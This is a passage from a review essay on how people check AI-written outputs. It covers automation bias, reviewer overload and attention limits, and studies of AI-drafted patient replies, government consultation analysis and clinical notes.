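Yet seeing a score does not always make reviewers worse. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged scores from three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95%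 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial did not test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately, so the traffic light may account for the whole effect. A rating of each output helps a reader choose which ones to doubt, but a general accuracy figure does not. The traffic light is in effect an LLM judge's score, so it has an LLM judge's weaknesses. If all three models miss a defect, the reader sees a green light on a wrong answer and may check it less carefully than with no light.

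### Explanations and links to sources

Designers often try to help reviewers by showing the AI's reasoning or its sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested both with 308 US adults. They answered eight factual questions, chosen because most people get them wrong, and saw an AI answer to each. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The participants answered correctly this often:

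| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 23% |

Explanations led people to follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases but slowed people down. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, people spent 1.39 minutes on a question with links and 0.89 minutes on one without. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 37% when people clicked and 24% when they did not, though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

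The best design depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way at every error rate, links alone would produce more correct answers than links with an explanation only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, adding the explanation would raise people's accuracy from 71% to 77%, even though they would accept more of the AI's errors. Someone who copied the AI would score 95%. People who know little about a subject can lose more by doubting correct answers than they gain by catching wrong ones, which is a serious problem for students told to check an AI tutor. This may also be why AI explanations are associated with larger gains over people working alone in *AutoAnalysis*.

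Links can also mislead, if the source only appears to support the answer. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors were initially right and CORA wrong in 48 decisions. The doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder.

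Explanations seem to help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task independently. A link from each sentence of a summary to the right minute of the recording meets that condition, unlike a fluent paragraph on why the summary is accurate. In medicine, *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised study in which visual explanations failed to remove the harm from systematically biased AI advice.

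### Warnings and highlighted passages

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other remedies in a randomised experiment with 400 people. They answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some participants saw a standing disclaimer that encouraged them to verify the advice, some saw the words the model was least certain about highlighted, and some saw advice that implied the answer without stating it.

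The remedies made people rely less on wrong advice, but generally made them use less of the good advice too. Highlighting had the least effect and made people think worse of the tool. Implied answers led people to stick more often with their own correct judgements, but took significantly more time. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to tell when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. Participants also tended to gain more confidence when they made the wrong choice about whether to trust the AI, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence of a good review.

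*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes from this experiment that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. This slightly understates the disclaimer's effect. But the participants saw it during a short test, and a manager who sees the same line above every summary for a year may well stop reading it.

### Deciding first and being accountable

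Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's, or answer a question before they can accept its output. *AI Watchdog* reports that this reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three versions failed, especially among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and notes the risk that doctors tire of alerts.

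The experiment closest to reviewing medium-stakes text is by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people writing tasks for which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. But participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so users' preferences are not a reliable way to choose between such prompts.

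How much work it takes to decide before seeing the AI's output depends on the task. A manager can write down the main decisions of a meeting in a minute before opening the summary. Doing so might also reveal omissions that are hard to notice while reading. A developer who has to write the function before seeing the AI's version gains nothing from the AI. A student probably benefits from trying the problem first anyway, but one who gets stuck still cannot judge the AI's explanation.

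Holding reviewers accountable has less direct support. Bengio and colleagues list accountability among the remedies researchers have proposed for automation in general, and note that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability. Sánchez favours having doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. The results from Beck and colleagues suggest that reviewers who have to justify only their rejections will probably reject less. Asking for a short reason either way avoids this, but it adds work to every output, and most outputs are sound.

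### Does oversight legitimise bad tools?

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 policies, Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He adds that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security, which makes flawed tools easier to adopt, and by letting vendors and agencies shift the blame for errors to the person who was supposed to catch them.

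Sánchez's review describes a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had always been free to ignore the alerts, but each saw one patient at a time and could not tell how badly the system performed overall.

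The reply to Green is that review can work when an organisation designs it carefully and measures the result. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screenings, which would reveal missed cases, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial did not separate the radiologists' contribution from the AI's, but it did test the whole arrangement against what later happened to the women.

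This is a better answer to the claim that oversight cannot work than to Green's complaint about policy. Green would still allow human review, but an agency would have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit that evidence for public approval, before adopting the tool. The Swedish trial provides this kind of evidence, which the sepsis system lacked.

Green was writing about government decisions that can seriously affect people's lives, and public approval would be excessive for a meeting summariser. But the demand for evidence still applies to any team that relies on its reviewers. Bengio and colleagues mention one inexpensive way to meet it, "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too much on the AI. A team could start by counting the wrong summaries its managers approve on an ordinary working day.

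## Reviewers with too much to review

A reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate and wants to catch its mistakes can still run out of time. Suppose one person has 360 minutes a day to check AI-written drafts, 5% of which are defective, and takes 5 minutes on average to find a defect when there is one. With 40 drafts a day, each gets 9 minutes, about what Lijo's formula recommends when a missed defect means ten hours of lost time. On Lijo's detection curve, the reviewer then catches 83% of the defects. With 120 drafts a day, each gets 3 minutes and the reviewer catches 45%.

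| Drafts a day | Minutes for each | Share of defects caught | Defects caught a day | Defects that escape a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 97% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 9 | 83% | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 80 | 4.5 | 59% | 2.37 | 1.63 |
| 120 | 3 | 45% | 2.71 | 3.29 |
| 240 | 1.5 | 26% | 3.11 | 8.89 |

When a reviewer's load rises from 40 drafts a day to 120, ten times as many defects get through, because there are three times as many to catch and the reviewer misses 55% of them instead of 17%. To bring missed defects back to 0.33 a day at the higher volume, the AI's error rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.5%.

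On this curve the reviewer can never make more than 3.6 corrections a day, however many drafts arrive, so at high volumes almost every additional defect escapes. A manager who counts only corrections would think that review had improved, because corrections rise from 1.7 to 2.7 a day.

### Less time for each draft

Patent offices provide some evidence that shorter reviews are worse. Naito cites a 2017 study by Frakes and Wasserman of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. More experience did not make up for the lost time. Examiners also tended to err towards approval, perhaps because they have to give reasons for a rejection.

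Overloaded reviewers may fall behind rather than hurry. Naito also mentions a study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office, in which examination took longer when the office was busier. The calculation above assumes that the reviewer finishes every draft the same day. A patent application can wait, but a meeting summary loses much of its value within a day or two, so its reviewer is more likely to hurry.

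### Attention over a long session

The calculation also treats reviewers as equally effective throughout the day. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, traces the evidence against this to N. H. Mackworth's experiments of 1948. His participants watched or listened for occasional brief signals and detected fewer of them after the first half hour. In three early experiments from different laboratories, with about 30 signals an hour, people initially detected 67% to 85% of the signals. Within two hours, those rates fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

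Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or prevent the decline. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, become less willing to report a doubtful one, or stop paying attention for a while. The last is hard to distinguish from the other two in the data. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people's ability to tell the difference held steady, but they became slightly more reluctant to report a signal, especially when signals were rare. A reviewer who tired in this way would still notice a doubtful sentence but let it go. Making it easier to raise a query might help that reviewer, whereas one who has stopped paying attention needs a break.

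These experiments used brief signals, such as a pause in a clock hand's movement, that people could not go back to if they looked away and missed them. A reader can slow down or reread a sentence, so attention lapses may do less damage, though the experiments do not show how much less.

### Rare errors and better models

People also miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

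If readers of summaries behaved like these players, making an error rarer might not reduce the number of times they miss it. An error in 1% of 10,000 monthly summaries would occur 100 times, and readers would miss it 8 times. At 0.15%, it would occur 15 times and they would miss it 11 times. The comparison is rough, since the rare items in the game may also have been harder to recognise.

The frequency of each kind of error seems to matter, as well as the overall error rate. Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that about 0.5% to 1% of routine mammograms show cancer, but a particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. Similarly, 5% of summaries may be defective while only one in a thousand reverses a decision.

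According to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people searching for rare targets seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting one and to give up sooner when they see nothing. Lijo's well-informed reviewer also checks for less time when errors are rarer, so the two effects overlap and a team should not simply add them together. But the low-prevalence effect can occur even when searching faster saves no money and nobody has misled the searcher about the error rate.

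This makes a better model harder to supervise, though not necessarily more dangerous. Suppose a new model halves the draft error rate from 5% to 2.5%, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 83% to 60% as a result. The escape rate rises from 0.83% to 1%. But if the new model's error rate were below 0.83%, fewer defects would escape than before even if the reviewer caught none. The danger is greatest when a model has improved enough to make reviewers careless but still needs review.

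An LLM judge can have the same effect on a reader, because the more defects it removes, the rarer they become in what the reader sees. In the running example, 5% of all summaries are defective, but only 1.7% of those the judge passes are.

Most of the evidence for the low-prevalence effect comes from image searches. The effect may not carry over to reading, though email experiments suggest that it can. When people handled 300 messages in a simulated office job, cyberattacks were significantly more likely to succeed if they made up 1% of the messages than if they made up 5% or 20%. But a suspicious email is easier to define than a summary that exaggerates what someone said. When a target is hard to define, people sometimes widen their idea of it as clear examples become rarer, which is the "concept change" in Cox's title. A reviewer might then start to flag harmless wording, causing more false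 alarms rather than more misses. The low-prevalence effect seems most likely to apply to errors that a reader would recognise at once, such as a wrong name or date.

Warnings do little to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024) note in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect* that it persisted in earlier research even when participants knew about it. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* had more success by changing the question. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, people had to identify the item most similar to a target on every trial, whether or not a target was present, and the effect shrank dramatically. Reviewers of a summary could similarly be asked which statement is most likely to be wrong, instead of whether anything is wrong. The experiments didn't involve reading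 text, so a team would have to test this. Inserting known targets and giving feedback has also helped in visual search, but mainly for the kinds of target that people saw in the practice trials.

### AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors' inboxes show what happens when an organisation adds AI drafts to an already heavy workload. At NYU Langone, a health system in New York, it is not uncommon for a doctor to receive more than 150 messages a day, and the daily volume has grown by more than 30% a year.

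*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) examined audit logs for 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no reply. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts they saw. Changes to the AI's instructions raised usage from an initial 12%.

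NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that replies started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for replies written from scratch. Each used draft therefore saved about 24 seconds, but staff saw about four unused drafts for every one they used. If they spent more than about six seconds on each unused draft, they lost the whole saving. The comparison of reply times doesn't show the time spent on unused drafts, because staff who wrote from scratch may have looked at the draft first.

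*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports how long staff at a Dutch hospital spent reading and writing when they answered patients. Staff who kept at least a tenth of an AI draft spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they acted and 74 seconds writing. Those who started with a blank reply spent 34 seconds reading and 88 seconds writing. The drafts replaced some of the writing with checking, and the total time stayed about the same.

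*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of such drafts, examines how much clinicians would have to change them. The researchers had 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at Dartmouth Health, a rural health system in the United States. They used about 144,000 to train models and drew test sets of 100 to 300 messages each from the rest. A judge model compared each AI draft with a clinician's own reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete.

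The best models would have reduced this editing by only 25% to 26%. But a reply from another clinician would have reduced it by 24%, so a lot of the editing reflects personal preference and doesn't imply the draft was wrong. Other differences are more worrying. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies.

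Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested the drug might require a change of diet. The doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. A hurried reviewer could approve the draft without noticing that it left out the pregnancy question, because nothing in the draft points to it.

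Dartmouth also reports that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves, but the researchers did not time anyone. Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that the drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live trials, staff seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

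These studies show that AI drafts can add to the work of review without freeing much time for it. They do not show how many errors reached patients, because none of these figures counts errors in the replies staff sent. The low usage is somewhat reassuring, since staff who reject four drafts in five are not approving everything they see.

### When review becomes nominal

Naito generalises the problem with an inequality. If V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time required to review each one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time, then proper review is possible only if

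V × L ≤ C.

With 120 drafts at nine minutes each, the work would take 1,080 minutes, three times what the reviewer has. The organisation can leave some drafts unread or have the reviewer skim them all. Either way, drafts still get approved and the process looks the same from outside. Naito calls this nominal review and argues that it results whenever the load persistently exceeds capacity while a person remains accountable for the errors.

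The persistence comes from different rates of growth. Adding staff or better tools usually increases capacity by a fixed amount, while the load can grow by a percentage each year. If capacity is C₀ now and then stays fixed, and the load W₀ grows at a rate g, the load exceeds capacity after

t = ln(C₀ / W₀) / ln(1 + g) years.

If the review load grows 30% a year, roughly as fast as messages at NYU Langone grew, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload, so Naito thinks institutions should limit growth instead of relying on larger review teams.

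The mathematics is simple, and the conclusion depends on the load continuing to grow. Naito restricts the argument to fields such as patent examination and peer review, where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical test can establish correctness, and anyone may submit as much as they like. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026), an earlier statement of the argument, explicitly excludes everyday low-risk uses.

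Many medium-stakes uses don't meet these conditions. The number of meetings an organisation holds limits how many summaries it needs, and a new customer for the software brings its own reviewers. Students can request any number of explanations, but each student usually reads only their own. Code is closer to Naito's case because AI can produce far more of it than a team used to write, although tests can check part of it. But the inequality still applies on any particular day, so a manager with 15 summaries to approve before lunch is overloaded even if the number never grows.

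Naito also doubts that AI can relieve the reviewers, since someone would have to verify the AI that does the checking. This objection is too strong for medium stakes. A team can measure an AI judge's error rates on a human-labelled sample and decide how much to rely on it, without verifying every verdict.

### Who takes the blame

Overload also raises the question of who is responsible for the errors that reviewers miss. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest person protects the technology's reputation, even though that person had little control over what happened.

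One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off pumps that could have cooled the core. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects to judging those actions without considering the control room's design and the managers who had ignored earlier faults.

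The reviewer with 120 drafts a day is in a similar position. They let through more than three defects a day because someone else set the volume, but the log shows that they approved each one. Elish relies on a few well-known accidents and does not estimate how often this happens. The blame for a faulty meeting summary is also much lighter than for a meltdown. Still, the idea suggests that if reviewers cannot reduce the volume, take more time or refuse to approve, the organisation should not treat their approval as proof that anyone checked the draft properly.

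### Remedies

The easiest way to reduce the load is to stop producing drafts that nobody needs. NYU Tandon suggests writing them only for messages where they are likely to help, which would at least exclude most of the 80% that got no reply. A daily cap would reduce the load further. If each draft needs nine minutes, the reviewer in the example should receive no more than 40 a day. Naito would limit reviewers' time instead of the number of items, and carry unfinished work over to the next day. The reviewer can then give each draft enough time, but if 120 keep arriving, the queue grows by 80 a day, and someone has to turn work away or do it without the AI. Naito recommends using records of workload and errors to set the limit safely below the point where error rates begin to rise.

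Smaller batches and rotation help with attention but not with the shortage of time. If the reviewer takes a five-minute break after every half hour, within the same 360 minutes, each of the 120 drafts gets about 2.6 minutes, and the expected detection rate falls from 45% to 40%. The breaks are worthwhile only if fatigue would otherwise lower detection by more than those five points, which is plausible given the losses of 10 to 20 points in the early experiments. Rotation also has a drawback when the usual reviewer attended the meeting, because a fresh colleague would have to consult the transcript.

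Paying for more checking time deals with the shortage directly. Giving all 120 drafts nine minutes each adds 720 minutes of work a day and reduces escaped defects from 3.3 to 1.0. If an escaped defect wastes ten hours and repairing a defect takes ten minutes, the extra checking saves about 1,360 minutes a day, more than it takes. If an escaped defect wastes only one hour, it saves about 115 minutes, which is too little to justify the money. Pay may also have to rise as the AI improves. Naito cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which more accurate AI makes it more expensive to keep supervisors vigilant.

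If the detection curve is right, reading a random sample of drafts catches fewer defects than reading every draft, because the first minute on each draft finds the most defects. If the reviewer spent nine minutes on each of 40 of the 120 drafts and nobody read the others, 4.3 defects would escape each day instead of 3.3. But if a reviewer needs two minutes to understand a draft before they can find anything wrong with it, it would be best to read about 60 drafts for six minutes each. In that case 4.3 defects would escape each day, compared with 4.9 if the reviewer read all 120.

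A risk score makes selective reading much more effective. The judge in the running example would flag about 16 of the 120 drafts. If the reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of those and just over a minute on each of the others, only 1.6 defects would escape, or 2.0 if the reviewer caught none of the defects that the judge missed. More than a quarter of the flagged drafts would be defective, so the reviewer would find errors often enough to keep expecting them. A minute is too short to check the other 104 drafts properly, so the organisation should record that the reviewer only skimmed them and should not hold the reviewer responsible for what they contain.

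## Summaries checked by the people who use them

More checking time helps reviewers only if they have a way to find the error. If a meeting summary includes a false claim that the client agreed to pay for an extra month, a reader can search the transcript and see that nobody said so. But a reader can't search for something without knowing it was left out, so only someone who knows what happened at the meeting will notice an omission.

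A reader who wasn't at the meeting has to read the transcript to find what the summary left out. An hour of conversation is about 9,000 words, which takes nearly 40 minutes to read. Someone who could have written up the meeting in half an hour would lose time by using the tool and checking its summary this way.

Suppose half of the 500 defective summaries in the running example omit something important and are otherwise correct. Readers who check every statement but don't know what else happened can catch at most 250 of the 500. At least 2.5% of all summaries would then go out defective, unless the LLM judge catches the omissions, which judges do unevenly.

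The problem is much smaller when people use thousands of summaries together and no single omission matters much. The UK government's tool for analysing public consultations is a well-documented example.

### How Consult works

The government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample to draw up a list of themes, then read all the responses and record which themes each one mentions. Consult, a tool from the government's Incubator for AI, does most of this work with language models:

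1. The software processes all the responses to a question and proposes a list of themes.
2. Officials who know the policy area merge, split, add or reword themes until they are ready to sign off the list.
3. A language model maps each response to the themes it mentions.

Consult maps each response to a list of themes, then counts how many responses mention each theme. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials divided up the responses and checked the mapping of each one. They saw the response next to the list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and changed any they disagreed with. They left Consult's choices unchanged for 60% of responses, and the median check took 23 seconds.

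The officials could work this fast because most responses were short. Those that took 20 to 30 seconds to check averaged 48 words, so a reviewer could read the whole source and notice a missing theme as easily as a wrong one. The officials added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so in their view most of the tool's mistakes were omissions.

### F1 scores and the ranking of themes

Makinson and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepts, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

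F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the tool assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer decides on A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. If the tool assigns all three and the reviewer removes C, F1 is also 0.8, so the score doesn't show whether a tool tends to miss themes or add wrong ones. In Scotland, the average F1 over all responses was 0.76. Because most responses scored 1, the ones that reviewers changed must have averaged about 0.5 or lower.

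That would be poor if someone had to act on each response, but officials mainly want to know which themes are most common. Suppose that n of N responses really mention a theme, and that the tool detects a share r of those and wrongly assigns the theme to a share f of the others. The expected count is

n × r + (N − n) × f = N × f + n × (r − f).

If r and f are the same for every theme, and r is larger than f, a more common theme always has a higher expected count. The tool could miss a fifth of all mentions and still rank the themes correctly, apart from near ties. The ranking goes wrong when the tool handles some themes worse than others, as it did on one question in the Scottish consultation:

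| Theme | Consult's count | Added by reviewers | Removed by reviewers | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 16 | 84 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 70 | 18 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 35 | 2 | 142 |
| E | 68 | 17 | 11 | 74 |
| D | 61 | 14 | 13 | 62 |
| F | 53 | 29 | 11 | 71 |

Consult assigned theme A too often and missed about a fifth of the responses that mentioned B. Makinson and colleagues describe the effect on rankings as negligible and point out that the same three themes stayed at the top. But A and B changed places, so an official who asked for the public's main concern would have got the wrong answer. Across the six questions, themes moved by about one place on average, and one or two moved by five.

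More responses will not remove this kind of bias, so a team should check precision and recall for each of the leading themes, as well as the average F1.

### Larger trials and the effect of a draft

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, used Consult on a much larger set of responses in 2025. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult's F1 score was 0.79 against one group of reviewers and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

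Twenty-two hours is less than two seconds per response, so the experts' periodic checks must have covered only a sample. At the median Scottish pace, they could have checked about 3,400 responses. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that about 96% of its 50,114 responses came through four campaigns. Its policy experts individually read the long submissions from regulators, water companies and environmental groups. This was a sensible use of their time, since one wrong mapping among thousands of campaign responses hardly changes a count, but a detailed submission may contain evidence that appears nowhere else.

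The government also says that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is misleading because Consult had two chances to match. If a third group of people independently matched each of the first two 55% of the time, it would match at least one of them 80% of the time.

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a further trial, for the Department for Work and Pensions, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult's average F1 score against a reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Common themes moved by only half a place in the rankings. But all the reviewers started with Consult's choices in front of them, and a reviewer who simply accepts those choices gives the tool a perfect score.

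The comparison would favour Consult even if the reviewers made changes at random. They left its mapping unchanged in 73% of responses. If two reviewers each did so independently, both would leave a given response unchanged only 53% of the time, and when both made changes, those changes would often differ. So two reviewers would usually agree with each other less than either agreed with Consult's mapping.

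The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports both kinds of test for a similar tool. In the blind test, people analysed the responses without seeing the tool's output, whereas in live use they edited its draft.

| | Blind test | People edited the tool's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool also found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for mapping themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

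The two tests used different sets of responses, so anchoring on the draft may not explain the whole gap. Two questions on which researchers each coded 50 responses allow a closer comparison. On the question they coded blind, the researchers agreed with each other more than with the tool (a kappa of 0.77 against 0.60). On the one where they edited the tool's draft, they agreed with the tool more than with each other (0.92 against 0.75). These samples are small, and on eight other questions, crowdworkers labelling blind agreed with the tool slightly more than with each other. The tool may well be about as good as an ordinary human coder, but the blind figures are the ones to use in judging that.

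### Finding a missing theme

A theme missing from the list gets a count of zero, however accurate the mapping is. In the blind test, the transport department's tool missed a quarter of the themes people found. The department therefore has people review the list of themes and makes a formal check of the mapping optional.

The Scottish trial shows how omissions can get through this step. Reviewers marked 14% of responses as containing a theme that wasn't on the list. They used this "Other" label 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times, so the tool almost never flagged that the list was incomplete. Some of these labels were mistakes, or a way to record negative comments. But looking back, the officials often felt that Consult's original, longer list had covered the point, so human sign-off had probably introduced some of the omissions.

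The officials found the sign-off tiring, and each round was as hard as the last. They judged each theme from three example responses at first, and later from ten. These examples can show that a theme is real but can't reveal a missing one, because the software selects them to match the themes it has already found. The transport department's reviewers instead read a random sample of responses, which can reveal missing themes.

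The sample can be small. If 5% of responses mention a theme, the chance that it never appears in a random sample of n responses is 0.95ⁿ. With 15 such themes, the chance that at least one never appears is at most 15 × 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 111 responses. The department's own model, built from simulations, gives a recommended sample of 120 for a consultation with 5,000 responses. About the same number would be enough for 50,000 by the simple formula. Reviewers reported averaging 160 minutes per 100 responses, so reviewing the sample takes about three hours for each question.

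This method finds omissions without rereading everything, but it works only for common themes. A theme found in 1% of responses has a 30% chance of being absent from a sample of 120. Rare points can matter because people choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the counts don't measure public opinion. The department's tool therefore produces a separate list of rare but relevant points, which officials also review.

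### Records about one person

In a record about one person, a fact mentioned only once may be the most important one, and no other responses can make up for its absence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI tools that turn social workers' recorded conversations into case records. It conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools.

In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a CELCIS webinar transcript, researcher Oliver Bruff says that most of the people his team interviewed saved time, in some cases several hours a week. But they had no shared idea of what a proper check involved. Some skimmed the record for about two minutes and pasted it into the official system, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that some spent hours on checking.

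Social workers caught serious fabrications. One AI record described signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the social worker removed them. Other records mentioned the weather or a family's pets when the social worker wanted them to cover the parents' arguments, which were distressing the child.

None of the social workers thought errors remained in their own finished records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. The interviews do not show how common such errors are. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, local authorities have mostly evaluated the tools' efficiency, not their effect on people who receive care.

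A second reader may not help much. At the same webinar, the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway said that staff there must edit every AI-written note, and that managers then check that the records are personal and don't look AI-written. A manager who wasn't at the visit can judge a record's style but can't tell what it leaves out.

Doctors have produced better figures. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in California in 2024, in which 31 doctors used AI to draft 7,545 clinic notes from recorded visits. The doctors graded 356 drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day, and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

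| Error in the draft | Notes affected | Notes where it risked serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented something nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Included real information wrongly, such as a remark attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |

Omissions were more common than inventions, but a larger share of the inventions were dangerous. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Some omissions may have been matters of preference, since the question was whether the doctor would have included the information. Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained an error that risked serious harm. If the sample was typical, about 400 drafts over the two months contained such an error.

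The pilot measured errors before correction, so it doesn't show how many remained in patients' records. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes, and doctors left 15% of them unchanged. About two-thirds of the graded drafts had no problem to correct, so this isn't alarming in itself. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% from doctor to doctor, and differences in the quality of the drafts are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Some doctors probably rewrote sound text to suit their own style, and others may have read very little.

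For *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used ambient AI tools to write notes. Of these users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. While 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. About one in seven rated the errors they found as significant to critical. Even so, 55% thought the AI's notes were better than standard ones; busy doctors also leave things out when they write notes themselves.

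These figures include only the errors that doctors noticed. The doctors most often reported extra errors when several people were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex history (35%) or when the patient's first language was not English (31%). At least the first two probably also make it harder for a doctor to remember exactly what was said, so doctors may be least able to catch errors when the tool makes the most of them.

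### What makes the review dependable

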